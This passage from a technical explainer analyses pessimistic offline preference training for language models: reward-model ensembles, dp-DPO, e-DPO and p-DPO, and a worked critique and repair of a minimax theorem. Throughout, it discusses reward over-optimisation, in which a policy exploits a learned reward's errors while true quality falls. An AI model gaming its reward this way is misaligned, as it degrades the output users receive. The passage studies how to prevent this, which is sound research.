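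The counterexample is therefore evidence against taking the minimum separately for each response. It is weaker evidence about Fisch and colleagues' objective, because Hanneke and colleagues study how to select finished responses with binary rewards and do not analyse a KL penalty or a worst case over the whole policy.

### How large the set should be

If S is too small, it may contain no good proxy for the true reward, and the guarantee then doesn't extend to real quality. If S is too large, almost any change to the policy lowers the expected reward under some member, so the policy stays close to the reference. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

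Adding a reward model to the set can never raise a policy's worst-case gain, but the number of models matters less than how much they disagree. In the A, B, C example, two models were enough to keep the policy at the reference. A thousand near-identical models would have about the same effect as one.

In their theory, Zhan and colleagues set the size of S by choosing the gap in log-likelihood so that S contains the true reward with high probability, provided the true reward belongs to the class of functions under consideration. A developer who uses five trained neural networks has no such assurance, because all five might fit the comparisons well and still be wrong in the same way.

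### What studies of reward ensembles found

Researchers tested sets of reward models, usually called ensembles, in reinforcement learning before Fisch and colleagues used them for offline training. The earlier researchers were trying to reduce over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human annotators to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

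The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores for a response: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In the A, B, C example, all three responses have an average score of 1, but the variance is 1 for A and B and zero for C. With a multiplier of 0.5, the penalised scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so C ranks highest, as it does under the response-level minimum, but by a smaller margin.

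They first tested best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. The ensembles improved final quality, as scored by the large model, by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. There was no over-optimisation when they used the minimum score or the variance penalty, but there was when they averaged the scores with noisy labels, because one member's inflated score still raises the average.

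The ensembles offered less protection in reinforcement learning with PPO. Taking the minimum reward or penalising variance across the ensemble reduced over-optimisation, but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference labels for Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue. They also studied factual consistency in news summaries. They suspected that models built on the same pretrained network share its mistakes, so they pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times, giving 25 reward models at each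 size.

These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement by leading the policy towards responses unlike those in the training data.

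Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. On the tasks with preference labels, they added a term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. This dealt with the arbitrary constant for each prompt before the scores were combined. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Taking the minimum score for each response was generally worse than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

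None of the ensembles eliminated the problem. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. All the ensemble members gave these responses high scores, so taking the average or minimum score could not reveal the error.

The choice of labels may partly explain why the two studies differ. When a large reward model provides the labels instead of people, its biases count as true quality, and randomly flipping labels favours no particular type of response. Human labels can contain a consistent bias that every member of the ensemble learns and that a separate judge then counts as an error.

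### Making the members differ

Separate pretraining produces more varied ensemble members, but it takes a lot of compute. Training small add-on modules or averaging the weights of several models takes less, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had applied these methods only to models with the same pretraining. They object similarly to worst-case sets derived from a formula, because these account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in what the network learned during pretraining.

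*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model, which takes less computation than an ensemble. In the conference version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the method uses only the model's last layer for this estimate and then optimises the policy against unfavourable rewards. That version reports better results than standard RLHF on dialogue and summaries in an evaluation that involved human judges. The objection about pretraining seems to apply here too, since a single network's last layer cannot show what a differently pretrained network would score differently.

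Fisch and colleagues varied the data instead of the network, training each ensemble member on a subset of the comparisons with a different bias towards long or short summaries. This ensemble did especially well when the policy's training data favoured short summaries. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run brought no improvement. Such checkpoints share their data as well as their pretraining, so they probably share most of their errors. To vary the data, a developer must suspect a particular bias in advance and have enough preference examples on both sides of it to build the subsets.

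## Why does the worst-case problem become a forward-KL problem, and when does the proof hold?

The pessimistic objective is hard to optimise directly, because the worst reward model changes with the policy and measuring the policy's gain takes fresh samples throughout training. Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues replaces this search with a comparison between known policies. Each reward model r in S induces a policy, the RLHF optimum for that model:

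π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x).

According to the theorem, the induced policy with the smallest forward KL from π_ref, averaged over prompts, maximises the pessimistic objective. With five reward models, a developer would only have to compare five policies.

The theorem holds for some reward sets, including every convex set that has a worst model, but it fails for many finite ensembles. A small change to the set makes the theorem hold for these too.

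### The derivation

Let J(π, r) stand for the policy's gain under r minus the penalty:

J(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The pessimistic objective is to maximise, over π, the minimum of J over r. The proof starts by swapping the two operations, so that J is first maximised over π for each r, and the resulting maximum is then minimised over r.

With r fixed, the inner problem is ordinary RLHF. Its solution is π_r, and the expected reward minus the penalty is then β log Z_r, as shown earlier. Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward leaves

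β log Z_r − E_ref[r].

(For several prompts, both terms are averages over prompts.)

The final step uses DPO's expression for the reward, β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r. Averaging it over the reference policy's responses gives E_ref[r] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r) + β log Z_r. The partition function cancels, and the inner value becomes

β log Z_r − E_ref[r] = β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

The minimum over r therefore selects the reward model whose induced policy has the smallest forward KL.

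The identity holds in the toy case with responses a, b and c. At β = 1, log Z is 0.725 and the reference's expected reward is 0.675, a difference of 0.050. The forward KL from (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) to (0.592, 0.359, 0.048) is also 0.050.

### Why the direction of the KL changes

The reverse KL penalty cancels against part of the gain. Under its own reward model, the gain of π_r over the reference is

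β KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

Both terms are averages of the implicit reward β log(π_r/π_ref). Its average over the policy's responses is β times the reverse KL. Its average over the reference's responses is minus β times the forward KL, so subtracting it adds β times the forward KL. The penalty then removes the reverse KL and leaves the forward KL. In the toy case, the gain of 0.097 consists of 0.047 from the reverse KL, which the penalty removes, and 0.050 from the forward KL.

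The forward KL thus comes from subtracting the reference policy's reward. If the objective instead subtracted the average reward of the preferred responses in the dataset, the inner value would be the average of −β log π_r over those responses, plus a constant. This is an imitation loss, and Liu and colleagues obtain the extra term in RPO this way.

In Theorem 2, β times the forward KL measures how much a policy could achieve under r if r were known to be correct, and the minimum selects the reward model for which this amount is smallest. If S contains a model that gives every response the same score, that model induces the reference policy, so its forward KL is zero. The solution is then the reference policy, which is correct because no policy can gain anything under that model.

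### What the exchange requires

The maximum of the minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the maximum, because choosing a policy after learning which reward model applies is at least as easy as choosing it before. The two can differ, and the usual minimax theorems that guarantee equality require J to be concave in π and convex in r. They also require both variables to range over convex sets, at least one of which is compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded).

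Fisch and colleagues justify the exchange by describing the objective as "linear in r_tgt and convex in π", where r_tgt is the reward model. The objective is actually concave in π, because it subtracts a convex penalty from an expected reward that is linear in π. This error doesn't invalidate the exchange, which requires concavity in the variable being maximized.

The gap in the proof is that the reward set S may not be convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Fisch and colleagues define S as a finite list of reward models, and a finite list with two different members cannot contain all the averages between them. Linearity in r does not make up for this.

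The set of policies must also be convex, and it must contain every induced policy. The set of all probability distributions over responses meets both conditions. The set of distributions that a fixed-size network can produce generally doesn't meet them, so Theorem 2, like the theorem for distillation from a single model, applies to an unrestricted policy.

### A counterexample with two responses

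Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Model 1 assigns rewards of 1 and 0, and Model 2 assigns 0 and 1. Model 1 induces the policy (0.731, 0.269), and Model 2 induces (0.269, 0.731).

| Policy | Gain under Model 1 | Gain under Model 2 | Reverse KL | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.731, 0.269) | 0.231 | −0.231 | 0.111 | −0.342 |
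| (0.269, 0.731) | −0.231 | 0.231 | 0.111 | −0.342 |

The two induced policies have the same forward KL, 0.120, so Theorem 2 implies that both are solutions with a worst-case score of 0.120. Their actual worst-case score is −0.342, which is worse than the unchanged reference's score of zero. No policy can score above zero, because the gains under the two models always sum to zero.

A policy could achieve 0.120 if the correct model were known in advance. The pessimistic objective requires a single policy chosen without knowing which of the two models is correct, so exchanging the maximum and minimum gives a different problem.

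A smaller β makes the error larger. At β = 0.1, the induced policies give one response a probability of 0.99995. Their worst-case score is −0.569, but the theorem implies 0.431. At β = 10, the induced policies are close to the reference. Their worst-case score is −0.037, and the theorem implies 0.012.

The A, B, C example in the previous section fails for the same reason. The reference was the best policy there too, and each induced policy has a worst-case score of −0.841, whereas the implied value is 0.309.

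The exchange can only raise the value, so in these examples it's still true that no policy's worst-case score can exceed β times the smallest forward KL in S. The mistake is to treat this upper bound as a score that an induced policy achieves.

### Replacing the set by its convex hull

The convex hull of S contains every weighted average of its members,

r_w = w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k,

with non-negative weights that sum to one. Replacing S by its hull leaves the pessimistic objective unchanged. As noted earlier, a policy's gain under an average of the members is the average of its gains, so it is never lower than the gain under the worst member.

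The hull of a finite set is convex and compact, so the exchange is valid and the rest of the derivation applies. The pessimistic value is then β times the smallest forward KL over all the averages r_w.

Equal values do not by themselves identify the best policy, although the proof of Theorem 2 ends once it has rewritten the value. One more step closes the argument. Let π* be the best policy for the pessimistic objective, r* the average with the smallest forward KL, and V the common value. Then

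V = min over r of J(π*, r) ≤ J(π*, r*) ≤ max over π of J(π, r*) = V.

Both inequalities must be equalities, so π* maximises J for the reward r*. The KL penalty makes J strictly concave in the policy, so J has only one maximiser for a given reward. For r*, that maximiser is the RLHF optimum, so π* is the policy that r* induces.

This policy is a normalised geometric mean of the policies induced by the members:

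π_w(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ × … × π_k(y | x)^w_k.

In the two-response example, the best weights are both 0.5. The geometric mean of 0.731 and 0.269 is 0.443 for both responses, and normalising gives each the correct probability of 0.5. A geometric mean gives a response little probability if any member with substantial weight does. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 with equal weights give 0.03 before normalisation, while their ordinary average is 0.45.

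Finding the weights is a convex problem. The function to minimise is

β log Z_w − w₁E_ref[r₁] − … − w_k E_ref[r_k],

in which the first term is convex in the weights and the others are linear, so every local minimum is also a global one. Its slope with respect to a weight w_i is the gain of π_w under model i. The minimisation therefore moves weight from models under which the policy gains a lot to models under which it gains little. At the optimum, all models with positive weight show the same gain, and no other model shows a smaller one.

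The answer can also differ from the reference. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C equal probability, and β = 1. Model 1 now gives them rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and Model 2 gives them 1, 3 and 0. Both models rank C last but order A and B differently.

| Reward used | Policy (A, B, C) | Forward KL | Gain under Model 1 | Gain under Model 2 | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
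| Model 1 | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.309 | 0.575 | 0.066 | −0.200 |
| Model 2 | (0.114, 0.844, 0.042) | 0.738 | 0.072 | 1.312 | −0.502 |
| Equal weights | (0.348, 0.574, 0.078) | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.737 | 0.056 |
| Weights 0.727 and 0.273 | (0.497, 0.415, 0.088) | 0.237 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.237 |

Theorem 2 selects Model 1's policy, which has the smaller forward KL. There is no tie this time, but the policy still scores 0.200 below the reference in the worst case. The best average gives more weight to Model 1, whose rewards vary less, and gains the same amount under both models. Its worst-case score equals its forward KL. Because β times any forward KL in the hull is an upper bound on the pessimistic value, no policy does better.

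In some of their experiments, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues averaged an ensemble's scores with equal weights, which also trains the policy on a member of the hull. In this example, the resulting policy beats the reference but achieves less than a quarter of the best worst-case score, because Model 2's larger rewards influence it more.

The weights are the same for every prompt because each member of S is a complete reward model. If the weights could vary by prompt, the worst case could combine Model 1's scores on one prompt with Model 2's on another, which would make the objective more pessimistic.

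Nobody can compute Z_w exactly for a real language model, but the search involves only one weight per reward model. A developer could choose some weights and distil a policy from the averaged reward, using the same squared loss as for a single reward model. The developer could then estimate the policy's gain under each reward model from sampled responses, shift weight towards the models with the smallest gains, and repeat. Sampling from the policy gives up some of the convenience of offline training.

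### When a single member is still the answer

The original theorem is correct when the best weights put everything on one member of S, r₁. For this to happen, the policy induced by r₁ must gain at least as much under every other member of S as under r₁.

A reward model meets the condition if it is a scaled-down copy of all the others. Suppose the reference again gives two responses equal probability, with β = 1, and two models assign rewards of (1, 0) and (3, 0). The first model induces the policy (0.731, 0.269), which gains 0.231 under the first model and 0.693 under the second. The policy's worst-case score is 0.120, which equals its forward KL and is the highest any policy can achieve.

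Fisch and colleagues illustrate Theorem 2 with a single pair of responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. With only two responses, any two reward models that prefer the same one differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, so the theorem holds in this case as long as all the models prefer the same response.

When there are several prompts, it is no longer enough for the models to agree on every winner. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, each with two responses that the reference gives equal probability. Both models prefer the first response to each prompt, but Model 1's margins are 3 and 0.5, while Model 2's are 0.5 and 3. At β = 1, Model 1's policy gains 0.709 under Model 1 and 0.297 under Model 2. Subtracting a penalty of 0.266 from the lower gain leaves a worst-case score of 0.031, and by symmetry Model 2's policy has the same score. Distilling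 from the average of the two models, which has a margin of 1.75 on both prompts, gives a worst-case score of 0.342, about 11 times as high.

A trained ensemble seems unlikely to meet the condition unless its reward scales differ greatly. A policy's gain must be smallest under the reward model used to optimise it. Over-optimisation usually has the opposite effect, because the policy moves towards responses that its own reward model overrates and other models score lower. The five reward models that Fisch and colleagues trained with different biases towards long or short summaries are also more likely to rank responses differently than to be scaled copies of one another.

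The theorem also holds for sets that are already convex, provided the smallest forward KL is attained. The earlier example is one such set: it contains every reward model that scores a 0.5 higher than b, whatever its score for c. The induced policies differ only in the probability they give to c, and the forward KL is smallest when this probability stays at the reference value of 0.10. The resulting policy, (0.560, 0.340, 0.10), matches the one found earlier by considering the worst case directly, and its forward KL of 0.028 equals its worst-case score.

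### A version of the exchange with explicit conditions

Liu and colleagues state a condition on the reward models under which the exchange is valid. Instead of a fixed list, they allow any reward model in a class R and add its loss on the preference data to the objective:

φ(π, r) = η J(π, r) + L(r).

L(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss, and the positive number η sets the weight of J. The minimum over r favours reward models that give the policy a low J, but a model that fits the comparisons poorly can attain the minimum only if the reduction in ηJ outweighs its higher loss.

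Their Theorem 5.6 assumes that R is compact and that φ is "convex-like" on R. For any two models r₁ and r₂ in R and any weight α between 0 and 1, R must contain a model r₃ such that

φ(π, r₃) ≤ α φ(π, r₁) + (1 − α) φ(π, r₂)

for every policy π. The same r₃ has to work for all policies. If R is convex, the weighted average of r₁ and r₂ can serve as r₃, because J is linear in the reward and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex. Liu and colleagues give linear reward models as an example.

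The two-response ensemble fails this test because neither model can serve as r₃ for every policy. Suppose both models have the same loss on the data, and let α = 0.5. The gains on the right-hand side then cancel for every policy. For the policy (0.9, 0.1), the gain under Model 1 is 0.4, which violates the inequality, so r₃ would have to be Model 2. For (0.1, 0.9), the gain under Model 2 is 0.4, so r₃ would have to be Model 1.

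Under these assumptions, the max-min problem has the same value as the min-max problem. The RLHF optimum for the reward model that solves the min-max problem also solves the original max-min problem. Liu and colleagues attribute the second result to the KL penalty, which makes the objective strongly concave in the policy. Strong concavity makes the optimal policy unique, which is the property the convex-hull argument used.

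They need this result because they prove a guarantee for the original problem but derive their training loss from the exchanged one. Theorem 5.6 extends the guarantee to the exact minimiser of that loss. With high probability, the minimiser's shortfall in true reward against any policy that the data cover well shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The corresponding step fails for a finite ensemble. The best pessimistic policy never does worse than the reference under any member of S, but in the two-response example the policy given by Theorem 2 lost 0.231 under Model 2.

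These assumptions are also idealised. A neural network usually cannot reproduce the average output of two others of the same size, so the reward functions that such networks can express do not form a convex set. The convex-like condition is weaker than convexity but hard to check, because it must hold for every policy at once. Taking the convex hull of an ensemble avoids this difficulty, since averaging the members' scores requires no new network.

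### The adversary inside the KL penalty

The pessimistic objective takes an explicit minimum over reward models. The KL penalty contains a second minimum of its own, which is present even in ordinary RLHF with a single reward model. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the penalty as a game against an imagined adversary who changes the rewards after seeing the policy. (They call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the forward KL, the opposite of the usage of Fisch and colleagues, and their β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight.)

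In the notation used so far, the adversary subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, subject to

Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

A policy's expected reward after the worst permitted change equals its original expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the policy's regularised score, so its expected reward is at least that high under any permitted change.

The constraint forces the adversary to balance cuts with increases. Lowering every reward would make each exponential greater than one and violate the limit. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst change is

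Δ(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

which is the policy's implicit reward from DPO. The adversary lowers the reward of responses that the policy has made more likely and raises the reward of those it has made less likely.

In the toy case with β = 1, subtracting the RLHF optimum's implicit rewards from the true rewards leaves 0.725, which is log Z, for all three responses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward after the subtraction. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition and use it to check whether a policy is optimal. Similarly, at the best weights in the convex hull, the gains are equal under all models with positive weight.

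They also computed the worst-case reward changes in a small grid world, where an agent receives 5 for picking up a reward and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving right to the goal and raised the reward for moving up or down towards the water. Stronger regularisation protected the agent against larger cuts but lowered the value of the objective. With weak regularisation, the agent acted almost deterministically, and the adversary could change the rewards much less.

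The constraint also limits this protection. Since no term in the sum can exceed one, the adversary cannot lower a response's reward by more than β log(1/π_ref(y)). At β = 0.1, this limit is 0.08 for a response that the reference policy produces 45% of the time and 1.38 for one that it produces once in a million. If the reward model overrates that rare response by 3, the true reward is outside the permitted range, even if all rewards are also shifted by a constant of less than 1.62, so the guarantee does not apply.

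For a single reward model, the maximum and minimum can be exchanged. The constraint defines a convex set of changes, and the adversary does best by making all responses equally good, with a value of β log Z. The failure in Theorem 2 comes entirely from the gaps between the members of S.

The two kinds of pessimism also depend on different information. The reward changes implicit in the KL penalty depend on β and the reference policy, but not on which responses annotators compared. In the toy case with β = 1, the adversary can cut c's reward by up to 2.30 and a's by up to 0.80, because c is rarer under the reference policy. These limits would not change if annotators had compared c with a thousand other responses. Only the choice of S can make the objective more pessimistic about c when the comparisons contain no evidence about it.

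## How is the pessimistic objective trained?

The goal in Theorem 2 is to find the policy with the smallest forward KL among those that the reward models in S induce. Nobody can compute these induced policies exactly for a real language model, so instead of requiring the policy to match a reward model, Fisch and colleagues penalize it for failing to match one.

### From a constraint to a loss

If the training pairs cover every response, a reward model r induces a policy exactly when the policy's distillation error under r is zero. Fisch and colleagues allow some error at a price α > 0 and minimise

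β KL(π_ref ‖ π) + α min over r in S of L_distill(r, π).

L_distill(r, π) is the distillation error, averaged over the training pairs. Dividing by α gives the loss they use in training:

L = min over r in S of L_distill(r, π) + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π), with γ = β/α.

The policy stays close to one of the reward models when γ is small and moves toward the reference policy as γ grows. The method is called dp-DPO when it uses a single reward model and e-DPO when it uses an ensemble.

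The pessimistic loss uses the reward model that the policy already fits best because the distance from the policy to the set is the distance to the nearest point in it. This minimum only measures that distance. The pessimism comes from minimising the forward KL, which favours the reward models under which there is the least to gain.

### The training loop

Training takes six steps:

1. Train the reward models on the preference pairs, or on different subsets of them.
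2. Score both responses in every training pair with every reward model, and store the differences.
3. Sample responses to the training prompts from the reference policy.
4. For a batch of pairs, compute the policy's implicit margins and their average squared error against each reward model's stored differences. Keep the smallest of these errors.
5. Add γ times the average of −log π(y | x) over a batch of the reference's samples.
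6. Take a gradient step on the sum, and return to step 4.

The reference policy never changes, so a developer can draw samples from it once, before training. Most of the extra computing time comes from the reward models. One reward model added about 15% to the computing time in Fisch and colleagues' set-up, so five models trained for the same number of steps would add about 75%.

At the first step every implicit margin is zero, so the policy starts by following the reward model with the smallest score differences on the first batch. Fisch and colleagues used batches of 16 examples and took the minimum separately for each batch, so the policy can follow different reward models on different batches. When they checked which reward model best matched the policy on each training example, the answer varied from example to example.

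Taking the minimum separately for each batch changes the problem. In the earlier example with two prompts, Model 1 has margins of 3 and 0.5, and Model 2 has margins of 0.5 and 3. A policy with a margin of 0.5 on both prompts has an error of 3.125 against each model over the two prompts. But if each batch contains one prompt, the policy's error is zero, because it matches Model 2 on the first prompt and Model 1 on the second. It has the smallest forward KL of all the policies with zero error, so training selects it.

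At β = 1 this policy has a worst-case score of 0.184. Each model's own policy scores 0.031, and the policy distilled from the average of the two models scores 0.342. Here the batch-wise minimum does better than the method Theorem 2 prescribes, but well short of the best policy. With larger batches, the result moves closer to that of a single minimum over the whole dataset.

### The forward KL as imitation

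The forward KL splits into two averages over the reference's responses:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E_ref[log π_ref(y | x)] − E_ref[log π(y | x)].

Training cannot change the first average. The second, with its minus sign, is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses sampled from the reference policy. The penalty therefore trains the policy to imitate the starting model, and it needs no labels or rewards. A reverse KL penalty would require fresh samples from the policy throughout training. RPO, from Liu and colleagues, adds a similar imitation loss to DPO but uses the preferred responses as examples.

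The policy starts out equal to the reference, so the imitation term's average gradient is zero until the policy moves away. Unlike β, which only scales DPO's steps, the imitation term also changes their direction, because it raises the probability of responses outside the preference pair.

Fisch and colleagues sampled from the reference policy because this gave slightly better results in their initial experiments. They could have avoided the sampling by imitating the responses in the preference data, but this would estimate the same quantity only if annotators had compared samples from the reference policy.

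A few samples per prompt give a rough estimate of the KL. If the reference produces a response once in a million times, the samples will almost never include it, so the policy can stop producing it without visibly raising the loss. Moving a lot of probability onto an unseen response still raises the loss, because that probability has to come from responses in the samples.

### The unseen response keeps its probability

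In the three-response example, distillation from the pair (a, b) alone did not determine c's probability. Any policy with π(a)/π(b) = 1.65 had zero loss, including one that gave c, the worst response, a probability of 99%. The forward KL distinguishes these policies, since it is 3.85 for the one that gives c 99% and 0.028 for the one that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.560, 0.340 and 0.100.

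To find the minimum, let s be the total probability of a and b. For a fixed ratio between a and b, the forward KL depends on s only through

−0.9 log s − 0.1 log(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = 0.9. The distillation error does not depend on s at all, so c keeps its reference probability of 0.10 for every positive γ. The size of γ affects only how a and b share the rest. At β = 1 the solutions are:

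| γ | Margin between a and b | Policy (a, b, c) | Distillation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.500 | (0.560, 0.340, 0.100) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.450 | (0.550, 0.350, 0.100) | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.236 | (0.503, 0.397, 0.100) | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.041 | (0.459, 0.441, 0.100) | 0.211 |

As γ approaches zero, the solution approaches the policy that the pessimistic objective selected when c's reward could take any value. Setting γ to exactly zero would bring back the original problem, because all policies with the right ratio would again have the same loss.

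The forward KL also repairs the bag-of-words example, in which responses share tokens. The reward model scored "a b" one point above "a c", but at β = 0.1 distillation alone gave "a b" a probability of 0.007 and put nearly all the rest on "b b". The correct margin determines the ratio of token b's probability to token c's, but not the probability of token a. The forward KL is lowest when token a keeps its reference probability of 1/3. Token b then has a probability of almost 2/3, so "a b" has a probability of 0.222, twice its starting value, and "b b" has 0.444.

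Training may be slow when γ is small. Gradient descent first matches the margin, which makes "a b" rare. The probability of "a b" then recovers at a speed proportional to γ, so a short run could end before it has recovered.

### The set that one reward model represents

The last column of the table shows that the policy no longer matches its reward model exactly when γ is above zero. In Proposition 4, Fisch and colleagues interpret this mismatch as additional pessimism. If the trained policy has distillation error λ, then no policy with an error of λ or less has a smaller forward KL. Such a policy would have a lower total loss than the trained policy, which is impossible because the trained policy minimises the loss.

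Every policy that gives all responses positive probability has an implicit reward, so the policies with an error of at most λ correspond to a set of reward models. This set is a ball around the original reward model, containing every model whose margins differ from the original's by at most √λ in root mean square over the training pairs. dp-DPO optimises for the worst reward model in the ball. At γ = 10 in the table, the margin between a and b ranges from 0.236 to 0.764 within the ball, and the trained policy's margin is the lowest, 0.236.

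The developer chooses γ, but λ depends on where training ends. Fisch and colleagues started γ at 0.0001 and raised it linearly to 0.01 over 10,000 steps. They later found that a constant γ gave similar results for e-DPO.

The ball is unbounded in any direction that the training pairs do not cover. In the three-response example it contains reward models with every possible score for c, which is why c's probability stays where it was. (Fisch and colleagues state Proposition 4 under the conditions of Theorem 1, which exclude such gaps, but the proof does not use that condition.)

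The ball can be very narrow where the pairs provide scores. For two responses equally likely under the reference, the forward KL reduces the margin by at most γ/(4β), which is 0.025 at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. If the reward model overrates one of them by one point, the true reward lies far outside the ball. At settings like these, dp-DPO does little about wrong scores and protects mainly against what the scored pairs leave out.

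### One ball is convex, but several may not be

The proof of Theorem 2 needs a convex set of reward models, and a ball around one reward model is convex. Taking a weighted average of two reward models averages their margins with the same weights, and squared error is convex, so the average of two models in the ball also has an error of at most λ. The maximum and minimum can therefore be exchanged for dp-DPO. If the policy is unrestricted, the trained policy is the true optimum of the pessimistic objective over the ball.

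With an ensemble, the set is a union of balls, one around each member, and may not be convex. In the earlier counterexample, two responses are equally likely under the reference, β = 1, and the two models assign rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the target margins are 1 and −1. The reference, which has a margin of zero, is the best policy for the pessimistic objective, but the two balls do not meet at zero until λ reaches 1.

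They do not meet at any finite γ. At a margin of zero, a small move in either direction reduces the error against the nearer model and adds almost nothing to the forward KL, which is flat there, so training always ends on one side of zero or the other. At γ = 0.01, it ends at a margin of 0.999 in favour of one response. That policy is nearly identical to the one induced by a single model, which scored 0.342 below the reference in the worst case.

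A developer could avoid this by minimizing over all weighted averages of the reward models instead of over the models themselves. The error then measures the distance to their convex hull, and the set of reward models within a given distance of a convex set is convex. In the counterexample, equal weights give a target margin of zero, so the reference has zero loss. The change requires one weight per reward model, shared across all batches and trained along with the policy. It uses only the stored scores, whereas the search over weights described earlier needed samples from the policy.

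### Pessimistic DPO without a reward model

The same forward-KL term can be added to DPO directly. Fisch and colleagues call the result p-DPO. Its loss is

L_DPO(π) + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π),

and it needs no reward model. By the same reasoning as in Proposition 4, the trained policy is pessimistic over all reward functions whose loss on the comparisons is within some λ of the lowest possible. Zhan and colleagues built their theoretical reward set in the same way. The set is convex because the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of the rewards, so the exchange is valid for p-DPO too.

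Such a set contains finite margins even when the best-fitting margin is infinite. With one label, the lowest possible loss is zero. The reward functions within 0.1 of that loss have a margin of at least 2.25, and those within 0.01 have a margin of at least 4.60. The forward KL selects the smallest margin in the set, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin to remove the last 0.01 of loss.

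These margins all still favour the winning response. If the annotator made a mistake, p-DPO limits its effect on the policy but does not reverse it. With many pairs in the dataset, the limit applies to the average loss, so some reward functions in the set can contradict a few labels.

In the three-response example, with β = 1, γ = 0.1 and a single label for a over b, p-DPO gives the probabilities (0.863, 0.037, 0.100). The unseen response again keeps its probability, but the margin between a and b is 3.1, far above the true value of 0.5, and it grows without limit as γ approaches zero. To get the true margin, a developer would have to set γ to about 3.4, and could not work out this value from a single label. dp-DPO needs only a small γ because the reward model supplies the margin.

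### How confident p-DPO becomes

Proposition 5 gives a formula for p-DPO's margin on a single preference pair. With α = β/γ and α > 1, the optimum is

m = log(α − 1).

The sigmoid of this margin is 1 − 1/α, which is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the observed preference.

| α | γ at β = 0.1 | Margin | Implied preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 50% |
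| 10 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 4.60 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 6.91 | 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, the schedule that raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would lower the implied probability from 99.9% to 90% during training.

The formula relies on two simplifications, both of which Fisch and colleagues acknowledge:

- It estimates the forward KL from the two responses in the preference pair, as if the reference policy had produced them.
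- It adjusts the two responses' probabilities directly, with the preferred one held fixed. In a real model, both change through shared parameters.

These simplifications make the formula inexact. In the three-response example, α is 10 when β = 1 and γ = 0.1, so the formula gives 90%. The exact solution gives 95.9%, mostly because the simplified KL includes each of the two responses at full weight, while the true KL weights each by its reference probability of 0.45. For α below 2, the formula gives a negative margin, which would favour the rejected response, but the exact solution never does so in this example. In both, the margin stays finite and γ controls it.

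When the preferred response's probability is held fixed, the simplified loss also equals, up to a constant, the conservative DPO loss with a target of 1 − 1/α. Both methods give every isolated pair the same target, however close or clear the comparison was. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment, conservative DPO with a target of 0.7 did worse than ordinary DPO. If p-DPO does better than conservative DPO, the gain probably comes from keeping the policy's other probabilities near the reference.

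### Chained preferences

IPO also pulls every pair towards one fixed margin. On a single pair, p-DPO and IPO have the same optimum if IPO's target for the log-ratio, 1/τ in the notation of Fisch and colleagues, equals log(α − 1)/β. (Other work, including *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), defines the target as 1/(2τ), so values of τ are not always comparable between papers.)

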